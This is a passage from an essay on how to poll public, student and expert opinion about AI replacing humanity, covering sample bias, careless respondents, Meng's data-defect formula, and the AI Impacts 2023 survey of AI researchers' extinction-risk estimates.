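Pauketat and colleagues calculated how much of the disagreement several of these traits could explain. The traits explained about 4% of the gap in moral concern about AI. Given its make-up, the Prolific sample should have felt more threatened by AI than the other sample, but it felt less threatened. The two groups therefore differed in some way that the researchers had not measured, and pollsters cannot weight on a trait they have not measured.

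Both samples were made up of volunteers, so nobody can say which was more accurate. If Prolific members really are less worried about AI than other Americans, a survey of them would probably overstate support for replacement. The difference in religion might also inflate that support, since many believers hold that humans have a special place in creation.

Weighting is especially risky when few people hold a view. Only 0.7% of the Prolific sample, about 11 people, had not finished high school, compared with roughly 8% in the census figures. Pauketat and colleagues did not weight that sample by education. If they had, each of the 11 would have counted as about twelve people, and one of them clicking the wrong box could have added 0.8 percentage points to support for an unpopular idea.

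### Whether extinction would be bad

The closest thing to a poll on replacement is a question about human extinction with no successor. Coleman and colleagues asked three samples whether it would be good, bad or neither if humanity went extinct in the next 100 years. The two American samples came from Prolific and the Chinese one from Lucid, both online platforms. In an earlier study, Schubert and colleagues gave Americans only two options, "bad" and "not bad".

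| Survey | Respondents | Bad | Neither | Good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schubert and colleagues, published 2019 | 183, US | 78% | not offered | not offered |
| Coleman and colleagues, July 2022 | 185, US | 69% | 25% | 6% |
| Coleman and colleagues, February 2023 | 143, China | 70% | 21% | 9% |
| Coleman and colleagues, March 2024 | 251, US | 66% | 27% | 7% |

The share saying "bad" was 8 to 12 points lower when the question offered a neutral answer. The neutral answer may not have caused this difference, because the people, the years and the exact wording also differed. The gap between the first two rows is also barely larger than chance would produce. Still, it seems plausible that some people with no firm view choose "bad" when they have to pick a side.

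The neutral option matters even more for interpreting answers other than "bad". In the two-answer survey, 22% chose "not bad", and a careless journalist could report that a fifth of Americans are fine with the end of humanity. The three-answer surveys suggest that most such people consider extinction neither good nor bad. A poll that asked only whether replacement by AI would be "bad" or "not bad" would likewise group successionists with people who are neutral.

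In the three samples, 12, 13 and 17 people called extinction good. They aren't necessarily successionists, since the question didn't mention AI. Some may think humans do too much harm to animals or the planet, and others may expect the future to be miserable. Schubert and colleagues found that the better people thought the future would be, the worse they considered extinction, with a correlation of 0.51, which is strong for a survey of opinions. Pessimism about the future therefore probably explains some of the approval of extinction.

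Support for replacement could also exceed 6–9%, because a person who wants machines to carry on civilization could sincerely call it a disaster if humans died out and left nothing behind. One of the strongest reasons Coleman and colleagues' respondents gave for thinking extinction bad was the loss of all human progress, which a successor might prevent. Another was our duty to protect future generations, which a successor would satisfy only if people counted machines as a future generation.

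### Whether anyone should build superintelligence

Polls on superintelligence ask about building it but leave out what happens to humans afterwards. In Gao's poll, 75% of Americans called building superintelligent AI a bad idea and 6% called it a good one. In the same poll, 69% opposed AI that improves itself. The polling service's terms forbid Gao from naming it, so nobody else can check how it recruits its members.

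Other surveys have found similar but less dramatic results. *What Do People Think about Sentient AI?* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2024) reports that in the 2023 AIMS data, 63% supported a ban on AI smarter than humans and 48% agreed that AI was likely to cause human extinction. In the Future of Life Institute's October 2025 poll, only 5% wanted advanced AI as quickly as possible.

A year later, Americans were no more enthusiastic. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% held that view in a poll by the Associated Press and NORC. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

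Most of this opposition is about safety and speed, and a successionist could share it. Faggella wants a worthy successor and would presumably oppose an unconscious one that a company had rushed out. So the 75% who opposed superintelligence in Gao's poll did not all reject replacement.

The 6% who favoured it are more informative, because anyone who wants a superintelligence to replace humanity should want one built eventually, and many other people want one for different reasons, such as curing diseases. Sincere, considered support for replacement among Americans is therefore probably below 6%. This inference relies on one opt-in poll about a different question, and it assumes that people answer consistently, which they often don't. The 19% who chose neither side could also include some potential successionists.

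Quinnipiac also found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Some of the 25% who were not concerned may welcome that outcome, but surely far more of them don't expect it. Rethink Priorities, a research organization that polled 2,444 Americans in April 2023, pointed out that "concern" in earlier questions could refer to how likely something is, how bad it would be, or how anxious a person feels. When it asked how much people worried about AI in daily life, 72% said a little or not at all.

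### Feelings about AI in general

Max Roser, the founder of Our World in Data, suspected that wording might explain why polls on AI disagree, so he compared five recent American surveys. He found that negative views outnumbered positive ones in all five (Roser 2026, *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*). The sizes of the groups varied, partly because many people choose a middle answer when one is offered. In Pew's survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 37% were equally concerned and excited, and 9% were more excited.

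The date of a poll also matters. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* reports results for the same question back to 2021, when 18% were more excited, twice the share in June 2026. Nearly all of the rise in concern came between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, as ChatGPT became famous. Coleman and colleagues ran their first American survey in July 2022, before ChatGPT existed. Views on extinction may be more stable than views on AI, but a question about replacement concerns both, so an old result could quickly become outdated.

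American figures don't represent the world either. *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds* (Chalfant, 2026) reports that in 34 of 37 countries, Gallup found more adults with positive feelings about AI than with negative ones. People can like AI without wanting it to take over. Still, a survey meant to learn whether humanity consents to its replacement should sample from all of humanity, and polling only the United States, where AI is unusually unpopular, could mislead. Coleman and colleagues had 143 Chinese respondents, which is a very small start.

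### Why rare opinions are hard to measure

Suppose that 2% of the public sincerely favour replacement, and that 5% of respondents pick at random among "favour", "oppose" and "unsure". The careful 95% contribute 0.95 × 2% = 1.9 percentage points of support, and the careless 5% contribute a third of their number, or about 1.7 points. The poll therefore shows about 3.6% support, and nearly half of the apparent supporters answered at random. If half the public favoured replacement, the same carelessness would hardly matter, because the poll would show 49.2% instead of 50%.

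More generally, if a share *c* of respondents choose at random among *k* answers and a share *p* of the rest sincerely agree, the poll will show (1 − *c*)*p* + *c*/*k*. The *c*/*k* term does not depend on the sample size. YouGov's first poll on AI and extinction had 20,810 respondents. If they were a random sample, the margin of error for an opinion held by 2% would be about 0.2 points, but the 1.7 points of noise would remain.

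Careless respondents may also prefer one answer. If all 5% clicked "favour", perhaps because it came first or because agreeing seemed the safest way to get paid, the poll would show 6.9% support, and almost three-quarters of that support would come from careless answers.

In 2024, Pew reported that 12% of respondents under 30 on an opt-in panel had said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine. The true share is practically zero. Pew also repeated a question from an opt-in poll in which 20% of adults under 30 had agreed that the Holocaust is a myth. On Pew's own probability panel, 3% did. Some people who say they are young on opt-in panels are probably older. If an opt-in poll ever finds that one in eight Americans under 30 wants AI to replace humanity, false answers should be the first explanation to consider, before any theory about young people.

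The polls on AI also show hints of noise. In YouGov's second poll, 25% of Americans were at least somewhat concerned that an alien invasion would end the human race, and one in ten were at least somewhat concerned about all nine causes listed. Some of them are sincerely worried, and others probably clicked straight down the column. Gao asked what Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, is known for. Although respondents could say they didn't know, 5% said he was a musician, an actor or a member of Congress, almost as many as the 6% who called superintelligence a good idea.

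### Finding the noise

The usual defence is an attention check, a question with an obvious right answer, such as an instruction to select "strongly agree". Coleman and colleagues excluded 13 of 198 recruits in the first American survey and 59 of 202 in China for failing one.

But some careless people pass attention checks by luck. If their chance of passing is one in five, about 3 of them remained in the American sample and 15 in the Chinese one. Subtracting their random answers leaves about 6% in each country who sincerely called extinction good, so the apparent difference between 6% and 9% may be due entirely to carelessness. The one-in-five chance is an assumption, and people who cheat for money have learned to look out for these checks. In an earlier Pew study, most of the bogus respondents passed one.

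Asking the main question twice, some minutes apart, works better against random clicking. Someone who picks at random among three answers has a one-in-nine chance of favouring replacement both times. In the example above, that reduces the noise from 1.7 points to about 0.6. If sincere supporters answer the same way twice, the poll then shows about 2.5% support for replacement. The second version should reverse the wording, for instance by asking whether humanity should continue even if AI could take its place. This also helps identify people who agree with everything, since anyone who says yes to both versions has contradicted themselves.

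An open-ended follow-up is the most revealing check for a rare opinion, because so few people need to answer it. If 36 of 1,000 respondents favour replacement, the pollster can ask them all why and read every reply. Some will be about machines replacing workers, such as self-service tills, some will be gibberish, and a few may describe a conscious successor that deserves to inherit the world. The pollster should also question a random selection of opponents, or she will catch people wrongly counted as supporters but miss those wrongly counted as opponents. Respondents can now have a chatbot write a plausible reason, so a fluent reply is weaker evidence of sincerity than it used to be.

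The surveyor can also ask, as Pew did, whether respondents are licensed to operate a submarine. Nearly everyone who says yes is careless or lying, so their number gives a rough estimate of the noise. She can then check whether support for replacement remains when she excludes them.

None of these checks will catch a conscientious person who has never thought about the subject. Such people often make up an answer on the spot, which is known as a non-attitude. YouGov's results probably include some. Before YouGov mentioned any causes, 43% of respondents were at least somewhat concerned about the end of the human race. Later, 46% were concerned that AI would end it and 66% that nuclear weapons would. Anyone worried that a particular cause will end humanity should also be worried about humanity ending, so many people evidently formed their view only when they saw a cause that sounded frightening.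 Naming AI in a question could have a similar effect.

The simplest precaution is to let people say they have no opinion. Eileen Yam of Pew told the career advice organization 80,000 Hours in an interview that her team often offers "Not sure" in questions about AI, and that around a fifth of respondents choose it on some of them. A much larger share would not be surprising for a question as strange as replacement, and would itself be a finding. Rethink Priorities wanted to make sure its own questions were not collecting "pseudo-opinions", and it had a qualitative project under way on how people think about those questions.

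Embarrassment causes the opposite error, since a sincere successionist may not want to admit it. People who hide a view may still attribute it to others, so Rethink Priorities, surveying Americans on a related question, also asked them to guess how many others held the view. It estimated that 9% of Americans thought AI at least moderately likely to cause human extinction within ten years, while the average guess was 18%. Respondents may also be bad at guessing, as Rethink Priorities acknowledges, so the method can suggest that people are hiding something but can't measure how much.

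A survey on replacement needs a probability panel for its headline figure, because a few points of false support could outweigh the real support. Opt-in panels are still good for comparing versions of the scenario. If the pollster assigns the versions at random, each group will have about the same share of careless respondents, so the false support they add mostly cancels out in the comparison. They do shrink real differences slightly. If 5% of people answer at random, a true gap of 10 points appears as 9.5. A pollster with a limited budget could therefore try all five versions on volunteers and pay for a probability sample to answer one or two.

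## Using students, audiences and volunteers

Hugo de Garis, who was building artificial brains at Xiamen University in China, wrote in *The Artilect War*, a 2008 conference paper, that he usually ended his lectures by asking the audience to vote on whether humanity should build "artilects", machines trillions of trillions of times more capable than people. He expected humanity to split over the question into Cosmists, who were in favour, and Terrans, who were against. His audiences usually divided about 50/50, or 60/40 one way or the other. In Gao's poll of Americans, by contrast, 6% called building superintelligent AI a good idea and 75% called it a bad one.

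### Votes after a lecture

De Garis asked listeners to vote yes or no on whether they personally felt that humanity should build "godlike massively intelligent machines", despite the risk that the machines might one day decide to wipe humanity out. A yes means accepting a risk of extinction, which is different from wanting it. One person who voted yes may hope that the machines will replace us, while another may expect them to fly off into space and leave us alone, so the votes don't show that half of his listeners were successionists. The question also didn't specify the size of the risk, so people who put it at 1% were voting on a very different gamble from people who put it at 50%.

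The paper gives no audience sizes or locations. People who attend a lecture about godlike machines probably like the idea more than most, which might explain the large gap between de Garis's audiences and the respondents to Gao's poll. In that poll, opponents of superintelligence outnumbered supporters by 12.5 to one. If supporters had been 12.5 times as likely as opponents to come to the lecture, the room would have been evenly split before de Garis began to speak. That ratio is large, but not absurd for a talk that so few people attend. The comparison is rough because Gao ran his poll at least 17 years later, used different wording, and let people choose neither side.

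The voters had also just listened to de Garis. If his talks resembled the paper, he told them that human preoccupations "seem pathetic" beside a universe of a trillion trillion stars, and that Cosmists would feel they were building gods. He would also have told them that artilects might see humans as pests, and that a war between the two camps would kill billions. Three of his six arguments for Cosmism (human curiosity, economic momentum and military momentum) are reasons to expect artilects rather than to want them. In an early draft of his book, also called *The Artilect War* (2001), de Garis wrote that the prospect of building such creatures filled him with "religious awe" and that some of the possible consequences terrified him. His listeners may have picked up some of this ambivalence.

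De Garis noticed that most of the voters were "highly ambivalent", but his ballot had no undecided option. If everyone in the room had chosen at random, the result would also have been about 50/50. In an audience of 50, chance alone can move such a result by 14 percentage points either way, which covers the 60/40 and 40/60 votes too. His figures therefore fit a room of people with no settled view as well as they fit a room of firm supporters and opponents. He concluded that the even split would make the war he expected more bitter, but that follows only if the voters had made up their minds.

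He does not say how people voted. If they raised their hands, they could see how their neighbours and the speaker reacted, and he probably estimated the result by eye, which would explain the round numbers. Open to Debate, which stages live debates, has had its audience vote on a motion about AI from their seats. A lecturer could do something similar with paper slips that include "undecided", collecting one set before the talk and one after. The difference would show how the talk affected that audience, but neither set would measure the views of people who did not attend.

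### Tegmark's fourteen thousand volunteers

In 2017 the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, invited anyone interested to take an online survey that accompanied his book *Life 3.0*. He asked respondents whether they wanted superintelligence, who should be in control if it arrived, whether they would want an AI helper to be conscious, what a future civilization should strive for, and whether life should spread into the cosmos. *Superintelligence survey* (Tegmark, 2017) reports the answers of the first 14,866 people.

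He also asked respondents which of the book's twelve futures they preferred. In one, called "Descendants", AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit, and humans come to regard the AIs much as proud parents regard a gifted child. This is one of the few surveys to include the full replacement of humanity as an option. Tegmark showed the results in charts, which he promised to update as more answers came in, but he gave no percentages in the text.

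A percentage for "Descendants" would be hard to interpret in any case, because choosing one favourite from twelve futures doesn't show how people feel about the other eleven. Someone who would be content with "Descendants" but slightly prefers one of the human utopias is counted the same way as someone who finds "Descendants" monstrous. A pollster who uses these scenarios should ask people to rate each one.

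The other difficulty is who answered. Tegmark wanted "as many voices as possible", but most people who came across the survey were presumably readers of his book or followers of an institute that works on the dangers of AI. Such groups can differ greatly from the public, as did the effective altruists whom Schubert and colleagues recruited. The direction of the bias in Tegmark's survey is unclear, because people who read books about technology may be fond of AI, while the institute's followers may fear it.

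### Why so many answers can be worth so few

*Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)* (Meng, 2018) shows why almost fifteen thousand answers do not make up for this. Xiao-Li Meng, a statistician at Harvard, compares sampling to tasting soup. If the cook has stirred the soup well, one spoonful is enough, however big the pot. In a survey, random selection does the job of stirring, and without it a larger sample does not help much.

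Meng's formula for the error in a survey result is:

error = *ρ* × √((*N* − *n*)/*n*) × *σ*

The error is the share of the sample who hold an opinion minus the share of the population who hold it. *N* is the number of people in the population, and *n* is the number who answered. *σ* is the standard deviation of the opinion, which measures how divided people are. For a yes-or-no question it equals √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is the share of the population who would say yes. It is largest, at 0.5, when opinion splits evenly. The important term is *ρ*, the correlation across the whole population between taking part in the survey and holding the opinion. If supporters and opponents are equally likely to take part, *ρ* is zero and so is the error.

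The formula takes two steps to derive. Each person in the population gets a 1 if they took part and a 0 if not, and another 1 or 0 for whether they hold the opinion. The error equals the covariance of these two variables divided by *f*, the share of the population who took part (*n*/*N*). The covariance is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations, which here is *ρ* × √(*f*(1 − *f*)) × *σ*. Dividing that by *f* gives the formula. Because this is algebra, it holds for every survey, however people came to take part. It assumes that the recorded answers are what people think, so careless clicking and misread questions add further errors.

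Suppose someone used Tegmark's 14,866 answers to describe 250 million people, roughly the number of US adults at the time. If those people were evenly split on a question and *ρ* was 0.001, the middle term would be about 130 and the error would be 0.001 × 130 × 0.5, or 6.5 percentage points. The usual margin of error for 14,866 answers is 0.8 points. Meng also converts the error into an effective sample size, *n*/(*N* − *n*) divided by *ρ*², which here is about 59 randomly chosen people.

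In this example, a correlation of 0.001 means that 6.7 in every 100,000 supporters took part, compared with 5.2 in every 100,000 opponents, so supporters were 30% more likely to answer. That difference seems modest for a survey attached to a book about AI. The correlation has to be small because almost nobody took part. Even if all 14,866 participants had been supporters, it would have been less than 0.008.

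Collecting more answers in the same way would not help. If Tegmark had advertised in the same places until he had ten times as many answers, supporters would presumably still have been 30% more likely to take part, and the error would still have been 6.5 points. The margin of error would have shrunk from 0.8 points to about 0.3, making the wrong answer look more certain. Meng calls this the big data paradox.

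If supporters of an opinion are *k* times as likely as everyone else to take part in a survey, a true share *p* will appear as *kp*/(*kp* + 1 − *p*). With *k* = 1.3, 50% appears as 56.5%. If 2% of the public favour replacement by AI and are five times as likely as other people to fill in an online survey about it, the survey will show 9%. When an opinion is rare, self-selection multiplies its apparent support by almost *k*, and people with an unusual view about AI are the ones most likely to seek out a survey about AI.

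### Checking the formula against elections

Nobody can calculate *ρ* from a survey alone, because the answers don't show how respondents differ from people who didn't respond. It can be calculated for election surveys, because the count later shows how everyone voted. In a large academic survey of the 2016 American election, Meng found a correlation of about −0.005 between taking part and voting for Donald Trump. He calculated that, with a correlation of that size, answers from 2.3 million people would be only as accurate as a random sample of about 400.

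Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, repeated the exercise for 2024 with a survey of 60,000 people whom YouGov had selected from its panel to resemble American adults. Trump voters were again underrepresented, with a correlation of about −0.003 among people recorded as having voted. Chooi calculated an effective sample size of between 12 and 22 for every state. Wyoming's 88 respondents were worth about 17 randomly chosen people, and Texas's 4,222 were worth about 19. These figures are lower than they should be because they use unweighted answers and include people who did not vote, but they still show that a sample almost fifty times as large can be barely more informative.

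Chooi then tried to correct the 2024 results by assuming that the correlation would be the same as in 2016. This reduced the typical error in Trump's share of a state's vote from 13 percentage points to 5. A pollster who asks about replacement can't do the same, because there has never been a referendum on it. She can still show how much the result depends on who took part. If 9% of volunteers favour replacement and supporters were between one and ten times as likely as others to answer, the true figure is between about 1% and 9%. That range is wide, but a margin of error based only on the number of answers would understate the uncertainty.

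Knowing the direction of the bias can also be useful. If only 3% of the guests at a symposium like Faggella's favoured replacement, support among the public would almost certainly be lower still. This reasoning doesn't work for Tegmark's survey, because his volunteers could have been unusually keen on AI or unusually afraid of it.

Bradley and colleagues used Meng's correlation to criticize two huge surveys that overestimated COVID-19 vaccination in the United States. In reply, *Big data, big problems* (2021) objects that the measure covers only sampling bias and that no single number can show whether a survey suits every purpose. For example, a survey that gets the level wrong may still track a trend. This is fair, since a rise in support for replacement could be real even if the percentage is too high, provided the same kinds of people answer every year. But an open web page can't ensure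 that, because one mention by a popular podcaster could bring in different people and change the results overnight.

### What surveys and classes reveal about students

Students are also cheap to survey. In April 2024, student groups at Harvard emailed all undergraduates an invitation to a survey about AI, and gave 100 random respondents a $10 gift card. Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues (2024) received 326 responses to the *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* and kept the 273 from students who passed an attention check by picking "disagree" as instructed. Around 40% of these students agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

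This result is about a danger, not about whether AI should replace humanity. When Hirabayashi and colleagues asked students to write down their biggest concerns, 44 answers were about job losses and nine were about extinction. One student worried about jobs wondered "how many people will be replaced by AI", which is another sign that respondents may take "replace" in a survey question to mean job losses. The answers are also dated, since the best chatbots at the time were GPT-4 and Claude 3.

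Computer science students were overrepresented. Hirabayashi and colleagues doubted that this affected the results much, but in their data the students who had taken a class on AI (98 of the 273) were more likely to agree with the statement about extinction. If the survey attracted too many of them, 40% is too high. A university is one of the few places where this problem is easy to avoid, because it has a complete list of its students. A surveyor with access to that list could draw 400 names at random and remind each person several times, instead of emailing everyone and counting whoever replies.

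A teacher can learn about students' reasons in more depth. *How my students think about AI*, by an instructor at an American public university who posts on the online forum LessWrong as dvd, describes what students were thinking in spring and summer 2026. Everyone in the instructor's global politics classes had to submit written thoughts before the discussion, where speaking was voluntary. The instructor also drew on a day-long workshop for a student organization, which participants had chosen to attend. The post combines these sources into a rough consensus, mostly without counts.

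By the time of the discussions, the students had read about AI and its risks, heard lectures on them, and nearly finished a programming project with an AI agent. They still did not believe in "rogue" AI. They thought AI does what people tell it to and has no desires of its own, so it could not want to get rid of anyone. Many suspected companies of talking about extinction to distract people from lost jobs. The students thought it would be good news if AI leaders really did fear extinction, because the fear might make them stop.

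Extinction came up often, but dvd reports no discussion of whether AI *should* take humanity's place. Apparently nobody asked the students, so we can't infer that they would reject the idea. The post is more useful for showing how they might misunderstand the question. Someone who thinks AI can't want anything may be unable to make sense of a scenario in which AI systems enjoy their lives. In the comments, dvd adds that many students assume a sufficiently intelligent AI would know what is right and do it. Those students might accept a superintelligent successor because they trust its judgment, even if they don't share Faggella's view of consciousness. A pollster who hears this in a classroom can rewrite her question before paying for a probability sample.

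The classroom also shows why she shouldn't count hands. When dvd asked for a show of hands on the statement "I believe I will personally starve to death" because of economic changes caused by AI, many students raised theirs. Some may have meant it, but the instructor remarks that this generation is prone to "hyperbolic despair", and it is easy to raise a hand among gloomy friends. Students may also try to please the teacher. The instructor's students accepted one argument about AI progress because "the guy who grades the exam says so". An anonymous questionnaire, run by somebody who does not grade them, would avoid both problems.

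Students differ from each other as well as from the public. At Harvard, 85% said that AI's recent progress had surprised them, whereas dvd's students saw no rapid progress. Another instructor commented that some students at a state school had found the arguments about extinction convincing after a course that concentrated on them. A headline about what students think of replacement would therefore need to specify which students and what they had been taught.

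### Whether an experiment on students applies to everyone

In 1986 the psychologist David Sears complained that his field had based its picture of human nature on college sophomores. He argued that students have less settled attitudes than older adults and comply more readily with authority. Experiments on them may therefore exaggerate how easily people in general change their minds.

Druckman and Kam (2009), in *Students as Experimental Participants*, reply that whether students are suitable depends on what a researcher wants to learn. They agree that students are unsuitable for estimating how common an attitude is among the public. But an experiment is meant to measure an effect, such as the difference a change in wording makes. If the effect is the same for everybody, an experiment on any group will detect it, however unusual the group is in other ways.

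The harder case is an effect that varies from person to person. Druckman and Kam simulated a persuasive message that moves people with unsettled views by 5 points and people with firm views not at all. In a group of students, 90% of whom have unsettled views, the average effect is 4.5 points. Among delegates to a party convention, 90% of whom have firm views, it is 0.5, and in a random sample of the public it is 2.5. A researcher who tested only students would therefore find an effect almost twice as large as the true average, as Sears feared.

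She can correct for this by measuring how settled each person's views are and letting the effect depend on it. In the simulation, the estimates were then right on average for both kinds of people, even when only 20 of the 200 students had firm views. Druckman and Kam conclude that critics should have to name the trait that makes students react differently, instead of dismissing every experiment on students.

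Parenthood is one trait that could make students' answers about replacement differ from the public's. In the base scenario proposed earlier, people freely have fewer and fewer children until no humans remain. Parents and grandparents may react to that quite differently from people of twenty, and a researcher can't correct for parenthood in a class with almost no parents. Sears's worry that students have less settled attitudes seems less serious here. Hardly anyone has a settled view on whether AI should replace humanity, so the public probably resembles students in this respect.

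Schubert and colleagues provide a rare direct comparison between students and the British sample, although their scenarios had no AI successor. They gave 196 Oxford students either a bare description of a catastrophe or a version in which any survivors go on to a utopian future. Among the students who ranked the outcomes as expected, 37% (24 of 65) found extinction uniquely bad with the bare description and 77% (63 of 82) with the utopian version. In the British sample, the same change raised the share from 23% to 77%. The increase was smaller among the students (40 points instead of 53), but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance.

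So the students correctly showed that the wording matters a great deal, but their 37% for the bare scenario was 14 points higher than the British sample's figure. Neither group was a probability sample, so the true figure for Britain could differ from both.

The study excluded people who did not rank "no catastrophe" first and the death of everyone last. This matters more here than in the British sample. It removed 34 of the 99 students who read the bare version, a surprisingly high share, compared with 15 of the 97 who read about utopia. If all of the 34 would have found extinction uniquely bad and none of the 15 would have, the shares would be 59% and 65%, and the effect would almost disappear. That assumption is extreme, and the effect in the British sample persists under the same assumption.

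A lecturer could give students different versions of a replacement scenario at random, on anonymous forms, before teaching them anything about the topic. With 200 students and five versions, only 40 would read each, and chance could make two versions differ by 22 percentage points if opinion is evenly split. With two versions, the figure falls to 14, so it would be better to test a single change, such as whether the AI systems are conscious, and to repeat the experiment with next year's class.

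## Surveying AI researchers and other experts

A successionist could dismiss a survey of students or volunteers by saying they know too little about AI. Researchers could survey experts instead, but nobody is an expert on the whole question, because different people study different parts of it. Faggella's case for a worthy successor depends on whether anyone can build such a machine, whether people would keep control long enough to choose it, whether it would be conscious, and whether its existence would make up for the loss of ours.

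### Who counts as an expert

People who build AI know how to train it and what it can do, so they can judge whether a scenario is technically plausible. But their education usually doesn't cover ethics or forecasting, and they can be excellent at building AI without having read much about its dangers.

People who study AI risk know more about how humans could lose control of AI. But many of them presumably chose the field because they were already worried, so their average estimate of the risk partly reflects who joined. AI developers have the opposite bias, because people who think advanced AI is a terrible idea tend not to build it.

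Philosophers, neuroscientists and psychologists know the theories of consciousness, and ethicists know the arguments about what makes a world valuable, though neither group has reached agreement. Some of these fields are also so small that the people who advise on a survey may be among those who answer it. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) collected expert forecasts about computer systems that have experiences. According to its acknowledgments, the philosophers David Chalmers and Patrick Butlin commented on the survey during its development and also took part in it. This overlap probably does little harm to forecasts, but in a survey about replacement, respondents who had helped with the wording would know which answer supported which side.

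Neither AI researchers nor other experts have the authority to decide whether AI should replace humanity. A machine-learning researcher's answer to that question deserves no more deference than a nurse's. The better reason to survey researchers is that they influence what gets built. A pollster who surveys several kinds of expert should report each kind separately, because an average over engineers and ethicists would depend mostly on how many of each she invited.

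### How AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers

The best-documented survey of AI researchers is the one AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, ran in October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the procedure in enough detail for others to repeat it. The researchers collected the names of about 21,800 people who had published in 2022 at five leading AI conferences or in one leading journal. They found email addresses for 92% of them, and 18,459 of the addresses worked. Of the people at those addresses, 2,778 (15%) responded.

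AI Impacts invited everyone it could reach, so chance in choosing whom to invite could not skew the results. But the 85% who did not respond might have differed from those who did, and the team took several steps to limit the risk of bias. It first offered $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another 5%. The group offered money responded at a substantially higher rate, so the team then offered $50 to everyone. It also sent several reminders and kept the invitation vague so that people with strong views on AI risk would not be especially likely to accept.

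To keep the survey short, the team gave most questions to only a random part of the sample. Each respondent saw one of three versions of a question about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The versions differed in the cause or time period they specified.

| What the question named | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
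| Future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Future AI advances, within the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |

The first row is the source of the often-repeated figures of 5% (the median) and 16% (the mean). The mean is higher because a minority gave very high probabilities, which hardly affect the median. Both figures are correct, so journalists can make a headline calmer or more alarming by choosing which one to report.

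The last row is odd. Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause such a disaster, so a disaster from loss of control can't be more likely than one from AI advances in general. Yet the researchers who were asked about loss of control gave a mean probability 3.2 percentage points higher, and chance alone would rarely produce a gap of more than about 2.3 points. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine.

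Another pair of questions produced a much larger inconsistency. Some respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50% chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues can't fully explain a gap of almost 70 years between two such similar events. Framing evidently affects experts too, so a survey that asks them about replacement needs several randomly assigned versions as much as a survey of the public does.

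These answers are dated. Researchers gave them in 2023, the year GPT-4 came out, and opinion was already changing quickly. In the previous wave, 14 months earlier, the forecast for tasks had been 2060, but the median probabilities of extinction or disempowerment were the same in both waves. AI Impacts ran another wave in 2024 but does not appear to have published the results.

*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. In the 2023 survey, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 38% chose faster progress, and 27% chose the current speed. Researchers may well have become more cautious, but part of the difference could come from the wording or from who answered. As with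 polls of the public, we can infer little about researchers' views on replacement from their support for a slower pace.

### Why a probability is not a preference

All three versions of the extinction question are about how likely the outcome is, not whether it would be welcome, so the answers don't show how many researchers are successionists.

One question asked respondents to assume that machines able to outperform humans at every task would someday exist, and to divide 100% probability among possible long-run effects on humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad. The median respondent put 5% on the worst category, and 68% of respondents thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones.

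But the worst category read "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". A researcher might expect humans to die out peacefully and leave behind a civilization of happy, conscious machines, and consider that wonderful. She can't put this outcome under "extremely good" without contradicting the example in the question, or under "extremely bad" without misreporting her own view. She might also take the question to be only about the effect on humanity, and reason that extinction is bad for humanity even if the universe gains. Successionists could therefore be among the optimists or the pessimists, and there is no way to identify them in the data. This hardly matters for a survey of forecasts, but a survey about replacement should leave out the example and let respondents judge extinction for themselves.

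People who retell survey results often blur the same distinctions. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and reported that the experts saw about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* describes this result as one-third of the experts *considering* the development bad or extremely bad, which turns a probability into a share of people and a forecast into a judgment. The same mistake with the 2023 survey could turn a mean probability of 16% into a claim that 16% of researchers expect extinction, or even accept it.

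Citations of survey results also often omit half of the outcome respondents were asked about. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives 14.4% as the researchers' mean estimate of extinction risk within 100 years, although the question also covered severe disempowerment. Replying to critics in its *FAQ*, AI Impacts concedes that it is unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind, and AI Impacts says there is some evidence that the share for extinction is low.

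### The dispute over the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the 2023 survey after reading the questions. He told Scientific American that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything, which not every researcher accepts. He also thought that the survey focused on how much to worry, and that few respondents would have done a careful risk analysis before answering.

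Dietterich is right that the question about good and bad outcomes makes this assumption. The three extinction questions don't, so a researcher who thinks such machines are impossible could answer 0% to them. The results give no sign that the assumption inflated people's fears much. The question that makes it had a median of 5%, and its mean of 9% was lower than the means for all three extinction questions. The comparison is imperfect, because that question also required respondents to divide 100% among several outcomes.

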